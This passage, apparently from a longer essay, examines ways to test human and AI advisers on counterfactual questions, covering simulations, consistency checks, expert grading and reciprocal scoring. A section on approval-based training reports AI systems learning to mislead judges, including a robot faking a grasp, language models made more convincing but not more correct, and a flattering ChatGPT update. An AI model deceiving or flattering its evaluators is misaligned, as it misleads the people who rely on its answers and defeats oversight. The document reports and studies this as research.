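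Raytheon's procedure, called IMPACT, was meant to work for people without special expertise. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, reports on a competition in which teams of three used it to answer 18 questions over six days. The questions covered three counterfactual scenarios in one of five simulations, such as the board game Stratego. Each person studied the background material and similar past cases, then drew up a causal model with at least five factors and made a forecast. The team then discussed its disagreements, and each member revised their forecast.

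Widmer and colleagues then compared ways of combining the members' forecasts. The table shows some of the results relative to a simple average, using an error score where lower is better.

| Method of combining forecasts | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Include each person's earlier estimates | −0.0066 |
| Favor people who followed the procedure closely | −0.0052 |
| Favor people who were confident in themselves | −0.0009 |
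| Favor people who were accurate about factual outcomes | +0.0019 |
| Favor people in whom their teammates were confident | +0.0034 |

Including earlier estimates helped the most, though only a little. A person's first and final estimates can err in opposite directions. If the right answer is 50 and someone says 62 and later 44, the average of 53 is closer than either. Widmer and colleagues add that people had done most of their causal analysis before the first forecast, so that forecast was more than a wild guess.

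Giving more weight to people who were accurate about what did happen made the answers about what would have happened slightly worse. Chance could explain the differences, but they don't support choosing an adviser on counterfactual questions by factual accuracy alone.

Little has been published about FOCUS, even though hundreds of people made predictions in it. Quartz noted in 2020 that no research documenting the results had yet appeared. In its own summary, written after the program ended, IARPA credits FOCUS with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past but gives no scores. The 0.60 SD lead therefore comes from a news report about one round.

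### Copying a saved game

Ezra Karger, one of the superforecasters in FOCUS, later helped build a similar test for AI systems, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). It uses Freeciv, a strategy game modeled on Civilization. Each game is stopped at turn 60, and the forecaster gets a report on every civilization's cities, technology, money and history. The forecaster predicts the state of the game at later turns, up to turn 270. In one game, for example, the Komi had 19 cities, and the forecaster had to predict whether they would have more than 25 by turn 240.

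To create a counterfactual, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game and either switch a civilization's government to a republic or add 500 gold to its treasury. They then play out both the original and the altered copy. A model makes one forecast from the report alone and another after learning about the change. The "intervention gain" measures how much closer the second forecast comes to what happened in the altered game:

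gain = error of the original forecast − error of the forecast that allows for the change

Suppose a model gives a civilization a 40% chance of passing a threshold, then raises this to 70% after learning about the extra gold. If the civilization passes the threshold in the altered game, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, a gain of 0.27. Lee and colleagues tested nine models, and all had positive average gains, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the change of government and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

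A model can have a positive gain even if it estimated the effect incorrectly. Suppose the civilization has a 60% chance of passing the threshold whether or not it becomes a republic. A model that forecasts 30% without the change and 60% with it has an expected gain of 0.09, higher than the average gain of any of the nine models, because it estimated a 30-point effect where there was none. A better test would run each branch many times and compare the model's estimated effect with the true one. Lee and colleagues suggest repeated runs as future work.

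Lee and colleagues also checked whether models were reacting only to the word "if". Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models, had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a placebo condition that changed nothing. With the real change to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360. They take this as evidence that the content of the condition mattered and not just the wording. But 0.360 is well above the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, which suggests that a model can react to an intervention and still misjudge its effects.

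Even the ordinary forecasts were weak. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They could read the reports almost perfectly, so misreading doesn't explain the errors. At the longest ranges, about half the treasuries ended below the model's 10th-percentile forecast, when only about 10% should have. Forecast ranges were much better calibrated in Vivalt's test, but the two tests used mostly different models.

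### What the 0.43 correlation means

Lee and colleagues ranked 30 models by their Brier scores in the game and on ForecastBench's real-world questions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43. If the scores follow bell curves, the better of two randomly chosen models in the game is also better on real events about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

General ability could explain most of this. Scores in the game had a correlation of 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, and ForecastBench scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the same index. Taking these figures at face value, the link between the game and real events that remains after allowing for general ability is

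(0.43 − 0.48 × 0.68) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.68²)) ≈ 0.16

This figure is rough because the three correlations come from different sets of models, but with about 30 models it is too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.43 also covers only ordinary forecasts. Lee and colleagues did not compare intervention gains with accuracy about real interventions, and they describe their counterfactual tests as demonstrations too small to settle much.

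### Real data with an invented effect

Statisticians test methods of estimating effects with a less artificial kind of simulation, called semi-synthetic, in which they keep real records of people and invent the effect of a treatment. In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill took data from a trial of childcare and home visits for premature babies, removed part of the treated group in a non-random way, and used formulas to generate each child's outcome both with and without treatment. She could then score each method's estimates exactly. Many researchers have since compared methods on the same data. Schuemie and colleagues followed the same principle when they added cases of ingrown nails to medical records.

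The weakness is that whoever invents the effect can determine which method performs best, even by accident. Suppose a tester takes real school records and adds an invented gain from tutoring. One method assumes that every pupil gains equally and estimates that gain with a standard error of 0.05 SD. The second method estimates separate effects for the weaker and stronger halves of the class. Each of its estimates uses half the data, so the standard error rises to about 0.07 SD. The table gives the typical error in the estimated effect on a pupil.

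| Invented gain | Method with one effect | Method with two effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD for every pupil | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.40 SD for the weaker half, none for the rest | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The average gain is 0.20 SD in both rows, but the winner changes. In 2021 Alicia Curth and colleagues showed that popular tests of this kind favor some methods over others because of how their designers generated the outcomes. The designer also decides whether a hidden cause affects who gets the treatment. If the simulated records include everything that matters, a method can score perfectly and still fail on real data, where families' keenness may go unrecorded. LaLonde's test avoids both problems because a real trial supplied the effect. A tester without such a trial can at least vary the invented effects widely and report which ones each adviser gets wrong.

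The same weakness affects attempts to make simulated societies more realistic. In *The simulation manifesto*, Lustick and Tetlock (2021) call for simulations that replay history using theories from social science. *Replication Materials for “The simulation manifesto”* describes how Lustick's group used such a model of Syria to estimate how many civilians would have been killed or injured between 2011 and 2014 if, for example, Iran had not intervened. A commentary, *Reaction* (2021), objects that how often an outcome occurs in a model depends on the inputs its builders choose to try, so nobody can read that frequency as a real-world probability.

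A tester who only wants to score advisers doesn't need the simulation to be right about Syria. But advisers who share its builders' theory will score better in a realistic simulation. If a tester used the Imperial College model to simulate England's epidemic, an adviser who agreed with Wood and Wit would score poorly, even if the adviser was right about the real epidemic.

### Would skill in a game carry over to real societies?

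Freeciv has fixed rules and its computer players follow programmed strategies, so success there may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Real people also react to events in ways that a game's rules don't cover. In March 2020, for example, many people in England began keeping their distance before the government ordered them to, which simulated citizens would do only if a programmer had thought of it.

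FOCUS offers some evidence that skill can transfer, because the superforecasters earned their title by predicting real events and then did best in the simulations. But a tester needs evidence of transfer in the other direction, from simulations to the real world. The superforecasters were also unusually numerate and open-minded, which would help with almost any puzzle. Don Moore, a psychologist who studies overconfidence, told Quartz that people who overcome it in one area may not do so in another. The procedures may also need adapting. McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, built five versions of their FOCUS procedure for five sets of challenges. They present this as flexibility, but it leaves open how well any one version would work on a new problem.

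Testing the same advisers on both simulated and real interventions would give better evidence. A tester could have many AI models estimate the effects of changes in several simulations, then have them forecast real experiments whose results are not yet public, as Vivalt did. If accuracy about simulated effects predicted accuracy about real ones, even among models of similar general ability, the simulations would measure something useful. With 30 models, though, the tester could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.5 or higher. A more direct test would be to train a model on simulated interventions and see whether its forecasts of real trials improve.

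Some failures in a simulation matter even without evidence that simulated results transfer to real cases. Suppose a tester builds two simulated hospitals from the earlier mixtures of patients, so that survival rates are the same in both but the drug saves 20% of patients in one and 50% in the other. An AI system that sees only the survival rates and answers "about 20%" without stating an assumption has made a logical error, and the same answer would be wrong for the same reason in a real hospital.

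## What can be judged from an answer and its reasoning alone?

Some errors can be detected without an answer key or a simulated world, because an adviser's answers contradict one another. Suppose an AI system says there is a 60% chance that the father would have died without dexamethasone and, in a new conversation, a 50% chance that he would have lived. The two figures total 110%, so at least one is wrong, though nobody can tell which.

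### A bet that loses either way

Betting on both figures would lose money. If the chance that he would have died is 60%, a ticket that pays $1 if he would have died is worth 60 cents. If the chance that he would have lived is 50%, a ticket that pays $1 if he would have lived is worth 50 cents. An adviser who buys both tickets from the tester at these prices pays $1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so the adviser gets back $1 and loses 10 cents. The tester can settle the bet without finding out what would have happened, because the payout is $1 in both cases. If the two figures added up to less than 100%, the tester could profit in the same way by buying the tickets instead of selling them.

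Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this idea to score language models. If a model gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability q, their measure of the contradiction is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model in a market where each bet moves the price. It is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, and about 0.06 for 89% and 1%, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The second contradiction is worse because a 1% chance of the opposite implies odds of 99 to 1 on the event, while 89% implies only about 8 to 1. The team counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed more than half of the checks on opposites.

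### Checks for questions about effects

Those checks concern forecasts of events, but a tester can write similar ones for effects:

- **Rewording.** An adviser should give the same answer about deaths and about survivors. If dexamethasone prevents 12 deaths per 100 ventilated patients, it also adds 12 survivors per 100.
- **Dose.** If one hour of tutoring a week raises test scores, two hours shouldn't lower them unless the adviser can explain why.
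- **Groups.** If 40% of pupils gain 0.20 SD and the other 60% gain 0.05 SD, the average gain must be 0.11 SD.
- **Baselines.** In the Imperial College model, locking down a week earlier meant 23,000 fewer deaths than the actual date, which in turn meant 84,200 fewer than a week later. An adviser who accepts both figures should put the difference between the earliest and latest dates at 107,200.

People often fail the rewording check. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants chose a program that would save 200 of 600 people over a gamble with the same expected result. When its description said instead that 400 would die, only 22% chose the program. The experiment tested choices, but the same change of wording could also affect an estimate.

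A careless tester can mistake consistent answers for contradictions. In the RECOVERY trial, deaths among ventilated patients fell from 41.4% to 29.3%, a reduction of 29%, which means that survival rose from 58.6% to 70.7%, an increase of 21%. An adviser who gives both percentages has made no mistake, so the tester should ask for numbers of patients. An adviser can also consistently say that a treatment helps at one dose and harms at a higher one, since some useful drugs become poisonous. The averaging rule applies to average effects but not to the ends of 80% ranges, because errors in different groups partly cancel out. The tester should ask each question in a new conversation so that the model can't match its earlier answers.

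### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues built forecasters from eight language models and compared the forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores on questions whose answers were already known. Some questions came from prediction websites and the rest from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

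| Check | Requirement | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Same answer to the same question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Two events | P(A and B) fits with P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

For the conditional check, suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing, and a 50% chance that a court will block it if it passes. It should then give a 30% chance that both will happen. This check may be more informative because it is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording but fails this one, because their answer for both events happening should be 25%.

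Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The conditional check predicted those scores better than MMLU errors did, but the team tested only a few forecasters, all built on models from 2024 that are now far behind the best.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. The system did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy. For example, if a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, changing these to 55% and 45% removes the contradiction, but 55% is still far too high if the event had a 10% chance.

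Training a model to be accurate can also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on about 52,000 questions written from news reports of events up to April 2025. Each question asked for a short answer, usually a name or a place, and the model also had to give the probability, q, that its answer was right. Part of its reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, so an answer given with 80% confidence scored 0.96 if right and −0.64 if wrong. The rest depended only on whether the answer was right, because training on the first part alone made the model less likely to attempt hard questions. After training, the model was more accurate and better calibrated on later events, and more consistent on long-term forecasts, for which no answers existed yet.

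Even a perfectly consistent adviser can be wrong throughout. Suppose half of a town's pupils are weak and half are strong, and an adviser estimates what tutoring would have done for them:

| Tutoring | Pupils | True effect (SD) | Adviser's answer (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour a week | Weaker half | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| One hour a week | Stronger half | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| One hour a week | All | 0.06 | −0.06 |
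| Two hours a week | All | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The adviser passes the consistency checks despite getting the direction of every effect wrong, because its answers for the two halves average to its answer for the whole, and it gives the larger dose a larger effect in the same direction. Trials of tutoring elsewhere could reveal its errors, but no trial could reveal an equally consistent mistake about the share of patients a drug saved.

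### Standards for a counterfactual argument

If the answers don't contradict one another, a tester can look at the reasoning behind them. Historians and political scientists faced this problem long before AI did. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments, in their introduction to *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. Here they are, applied to the claim that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England:

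| Criterion | Applied to the lockdown claim |
|---|---|
| State clearly what changes and what follows | The lockdown starts on 16 March instead of 23 March; the result is deaths by 1 July |
| Use assumptions that fit together and fit the change | Whatever led the government to act sooner might also have led people to stay home sooner |
| Rewrite as little history as possible | Moving a date by a week changes less than giving England a mass testing system it didn't have |
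| Agree with well-established theory | Infections multiply for as long as each case infects more than one other person |
| Agree with well-established statistics | The assumed death rate among infected people matches what surveys and death records show |
| Predict other things that can be observed | Infections should have kept rising until the lockdown began |

The last criterion, which Tetlock and Belkin called projectability, is the most useful for testing an adviser because it connects an uncheckable claim to predictions that can be checked. Wood and Wit's criticism of the Imperial College model concerns such a prediction. If infections were already falling before 23 March, that is evidence against a model that attributes the turning point to the lockdown.

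A tester can ask an AI system for predictions of this kind. If it says that tutoring would have raised scores in the town that rejected the program because pupils would have had extra practice, then pupils in other towns who attended more sessions should have gained more. The tester should choose data the AI hasn't seen and write down in advance which results would count against the explanation, because a fluent AI could otherwise explain any result afterwards.

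A failed prediction counts against the reasoning, but a successful one may support several rival theories equally, just as every trial result fits both mixtures of patients equally well. Judges may also apply the criteria unevenly, especially when deciding what counts as "well established". In later research, Tetlock found that experts judged purported evidence from historical archives more harshly when it contradicted their own view of what could have happened.

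### Can experts tell good reasoning from bad?

Grading an argument may still be easier than grading its conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for questions such as whether utilitarianism is correct. People who disagree about the answer can often agree that a particular objection is relevant or that it misreads the argument. The team collected 951 critiques of arguments in philosophy, politics and AI safety, and rated how central, strong, correct and clear each one was.

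One of the arguments claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique an overall score of 0 or close to it, because the premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that all of her moral beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4 accepted the critique, giving it 0.9 out of 1 for strength and full marks for correctness.

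A model's scores may match the experts' without reflecting good judgment. Cooper and colleagues warn that most critiques written by models were weak, while nearly all the long ones the team wrote were strong, so a model could score well by recognizing the style. One member of the team also rated almost every critique, so the scores depend heavily on her judgment.

Good reasoning can also lead to a bad forecast. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, asked expert forecasters to read the reasoning behind 130 forecasts by Claude Opus 4.6 that were among its worst or did much worse than a stronger system's. The experts found significant reasoning errors in only 24. Some of the other misses may have been bad luck, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. The team also counted only errors that the model repeated in a second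 run.

In one of the 24 cases, the model gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would hold a nationwide strike of at least a week. It relied on a union leader's warning that there would be "no going back". At the same press conference, he also said that the union would meet later to decide when to start the strike. The stronger system gave 30%, and no such strike took place. A judge could have caught this error without knowing the outcome, but only by reading the source as well as the model's account of it.

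Discussion of how the forecast might be wrong was also one of the three most prominent features in 38% of the stronger system's explanations, compared with 10% of Opus 4.6's. But Liptay and colleagues had designed the structure of the stronger system's explanations, so the difference may partly reflect format. A developer who rewarded such passages might get a model that writes them without forecasting any better.

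### When the experts are the answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI systems can judge proposals for AI safety research. It used experts' preferences as the answer key because nobody knew which proposals would lead to the best research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

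Guessing would match half of the preferences on average, and if the 92 pairs were independent, a guesser's score would typically vary by about 5 percentage points. So 60% is barely distinguishable from chance, and the uncertainty is actually larger because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. The other leading models the team tested all scored within the range that guessing could produce.

The models' errors came partly from judging proposals on superficial features. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, which is also inconsistent. Models also favored proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, although the instructions warned against this.

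The experts had trouble too, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. Agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgments made after discussion. It reached 77% only in the final test, which left out pairs with similar scores, so that figure applies only to the easier cases. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

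More time would resolve only some of the disagreements. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a careful second reading can correct. Another 23% arose because researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and 21% because they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Experiments could settle many of the differing expectations, but they can't determine how much novelty matters.

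Even perfect agreement with experts wouldn't prove that a model's judgment was good. If the experts share a mistaken belief, a model that avoids the mistake loses marks. Performance looks very different when it is scored by experiment. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. This shows that a low score for agreeing with experts is a poor guide to what models can do when results are measurable. Opus 5.5 still might not choose better proposals than the researchers, because designing experiments and choosing between proposals are different skills.

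### Screening answers that nobody knows

An AI judge might still be useful for rejecting bad answers. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They had language models attempt the questions and other models screen the attempts. The screening models looked for factual and logical errors, and checked whether each answer matched its question by trying to work out the question from the answer.

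To find out how well screening works, the team first tried it on 500 answers to difficult exam questions with a known key. For the version whose approvals were most reliable, the published rates imply these numbers:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 16 | 24 |
| Rejected | 49 | 411 |

Only 40% of the answers the judge approved were right. Its verdicts were correct 85% of the time, but they would have been correct 87% of the time if it had rejected every answer.

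Screening becomes less reliable as questions get harder. If only 2% of the answers had been right, instead of 13%, a judge with the same error rates would have approved about 11 wrong answers for every right one. This may help explain the results on the unsolved questions, where people checked 91 of the 144 cases that passed the team's screening and found only 10 correct answers. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the screening had missed.

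Simple AI judges also overrated answers from their own developer's models. More elaborate screening largely removed this bias, but the judges still ranked the models very differently, and four models each came first under at least one judge. Nie and colleagues therefore advise against ranking models by screening alone. They used models from 2025, and newer judges may well do better.

Screening works best when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof, where a judge can check each step. In an answer about the father, screening can catch bad arithmetic or an invented reference. But if the AI system picks 30% from the range of 17% to 59%, nobody can ever confirm that figure, whereas people could eventually confirm the right answers to the Stack Exchange questions.

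### Why rewarding approval can teach persuasion

Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that people or other models approve of. This helps if judges can recognize good answers, but it also rewards anything else that wins approval. Suppose an adviser is right half the time, and a judge approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

| Change to the adviser | Share right | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved |
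|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 55% |
| More accurate | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| More persuasive when wrong | 50% | 50% | 65% |

Here approval rises twice as much for the more persuasive adviser, even though it is right no more often. If the questions are checkable, the developer can notice this by comparing approval with accuracy, as when validating any other proxy. Nobody can make that comparison for uncheckable questions, because only the last column is visible.

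In an early example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two video clips looked better. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that language models can learn to mislead people without being asked to. They trained models on human approval in two tasks, answering questions about long texts and writing computer programs, and gave the judges only a few minutes per answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the questions and 18% for the programs.

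OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Later that year, Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated voters. The models' vote share rose by 4.9%, and disinformation in their messages rose by 22.3%.

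Training on approval does not always make models less accurate. Judges with more time, or with access to the sources, approve fewer wrong answers, so training rewards persuasive wrong answers less often. A developer can also reward accuracy on checkable questions, as Chandak and colleagues did, and avoid rewarding approval on questions that nobody can check.

### Does debate help judges?

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. They hoped exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one, so that a judge who knew less than the debaters could still pick the right side.

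Experiments offer some support for debate. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Much of that gain may have come from the quotations, since unaided judges knew nothing about the story. That same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran a wider set of tests with AI judges. The judges did better with debate than with advice from a single AI assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, judges didn't consistently do better with debate than on their own.

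In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed factual claims about Covid-19. Human judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The improvement was larger for people with mainstream views about the disease than for skeptics.

The researchers knew the right answers in all of these experiments, and a good debater could often point to evidence for them. Debate could also help with part of the father's case, since an AI system could show that its opponent's figure of 70% is higher than the trial allows. But if one system argued for 20% and the other for 55%, neither could refute the other, and the judge might choose the better speaker. The tester should therefore let a debater win by showing that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

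## Can advisers be scored against one another?

A tester without an answer key can still compare one adviser's answers with another's. Advisers may agree because each has found the truth or because they all relied on the same source. For example, two epidemiologists who have never met may both estimate that an earlier lockdown would have saved about 20,000 lives. Their agreement may be evidence for the estimate, or both may have been influenced by the same newspaper article. The tester could pay advisers for agreeing, in the hope that this leads to honest and careful answers, but the payment would also reward agreement that comes from a shared source.

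### Predicting the other team

In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, the tester recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster's pay depends on how close their answer is to the other team's median. Suppose the members of Team B estimate that a policy would save 10,000, 18,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 60,000 lives. The median is 20,000, so a member of Team A who said 22,000 earns more than one who said 35,000. The tester can calculate everyone's pay the same day without knowing the true effect.

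The argument for honesty is that a member of Team A can't see Team B's answers but knows that Team B's members are skilled and are also trying to predict skilled people's answers. Her best guess is that they will give the answer careful analysis leads to, so she does the analysis and reports the result. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

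Other answers can also be Schelling points. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one forecaster, Anna, always does the serious modeling, only 500 million can win. This solution assumes that serious modeling leads everyone to the same number and that the prize is worth the effort.

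Forecasters may also have reasons to hide what they believe. Someone who thinks the other team is too optimistic has a reason to give an optimistic answer too. Someone who has found an important study in a language that few people read has an incentive to ignore it, because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information. If each of 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the study, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That chance would be higher if they all searched in the same places.

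Large teams don't correct mistakes that nearly everyone makes. The mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster's evidence is right on average and that its errors are independent of everyone else's. But if the evidence available to both teams makes a death toll look 100,000 too low, both medians will be 100,000 too low, and everyone will score as well as if they had been right.

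The method can also reward repeating a well-known figure. Anyone who looks up England's lockdown will quickly find the Inquiry's estimate of 23,000 deaths. A forecaster who agrees with Wood and Wit that the model behind it is unsound should still answer 23,000 if the other team is likely to say it.

### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions they could check. In early June 2021 they asked people online to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including new Covid-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 people remained after exclusions. Five people in each group could win $100. A separate panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

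| Group | How to win a prize | People | Median error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | Be close to the actual outcome | 423 | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Be close to the superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 |
| Controls | Win a lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters | Be close to the actual outcome | 17 | −0.87 |

Lower scores are better. Zero is the controls' average error, and the unit is the standard deviation of their errors. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two groups' scores, −0.52 and −0.53, but not the gap between either group and the controls. People who had to predict a panel's answers were therefore about as accurate as people who had to predict the outcome.

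The conditions were favorable, though. Participants had to match a panel with a record of accuracy rather than another team like their own. They also read in the instructions that being accurate was the best way to win, and each question came with a link to historical data. For the question of what an earlier lockdown would have done, there are no such data and no panel with a record of being right.

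The study also reveals little about calibration. Each person gave five values for every quantity, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group on a second score that used all five values, −0.61 against −0.51. But that score adds the squared distances between the five values and the outcome, so it favors narrow ranges. If the temperature is 75 degrees, someone who answered 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets a worse score than someone who answered 80 five times, although only the first person's range contains the outcome.

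Scoring advisers against one another may still save time on checkable questions. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck, and comparing forecasters with one another may identify the good ones before the outcomes are known. Testers can later check whether the comparison picked the right forecasters.

### Ranking pandemic policies

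In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers nobody could check. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 in 2020. They then made the same estimate for each of 13 policies (11 single measures and two bundles), assuming that the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. The table shows some of the results.

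| Policy | Deaths prevented in 2020, median estimate |
|---|---|
| Stay-at-home order, mask mandate and free masks together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Free masks for everyone | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion prize for a vaccine | 0 |

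The estimates are plausible in some respects. The separate estimates for the three measures in the first row add up to 64,750, so the forecasters allowed for some overlap between them. The two teams also ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

Some of that agreement was almost guaranteed. A bundle should rank above its own parts, and a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people should rank above a ban on gatherings of more than 50. Both teams could also read the same epidemiological models and news stories. The correlation therefore shows that the method can produce a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

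One part of the exercise could be checked, because the forecasters also predicted deaths without any sudden change in policy. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021, the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These errors cast doubt on the estimates of deaths prevented, though they don't invalidate the ranking. A policy that prevented a tenth of all deaths in 2020 would have saved 28,000 people if the median forecast had been right, but about 38,000 given the actual total.

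Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 7 (37%) said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, with an average difference of about 15%. Seven respondents said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four had thought the other team might be biased. The researchers had chosen these people for their accuracy, so advisers with less to lose might misreport their beliefs more often.

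Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later research. The two agreed that bans on large gatherings did little. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the most effective single measure, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders compared with other measures. The forecasters considered a stricter order than most American states imposed, which may explain part of the difference. The later studies compared places that had chosen different policies, so their results can't be treated as the correct answers either.

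In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival. On questions about these threats, forecasters have even less chance to discover an error they all share.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Reciprocal scoring can penalize someone who is right when everyone else is wrong. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to make honesty pay even for people who expect to be in the minority. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. In its simplest form, the score of someone who gives answer *k* is

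ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer *k*, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is this person's own prediction for answer *j*. The first part is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose 100 epidemiologists are asked whether locking down a week earlier would have prevented at least 20,000 deaths in England. Forty say yes and predict that 34% of the group will say yes. The other sixty say no and predict that 22% will say yes.

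| Answer | Actual share | Mean prediction | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26% | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| No | 60% | 73% | −0.20 | −0.08 |

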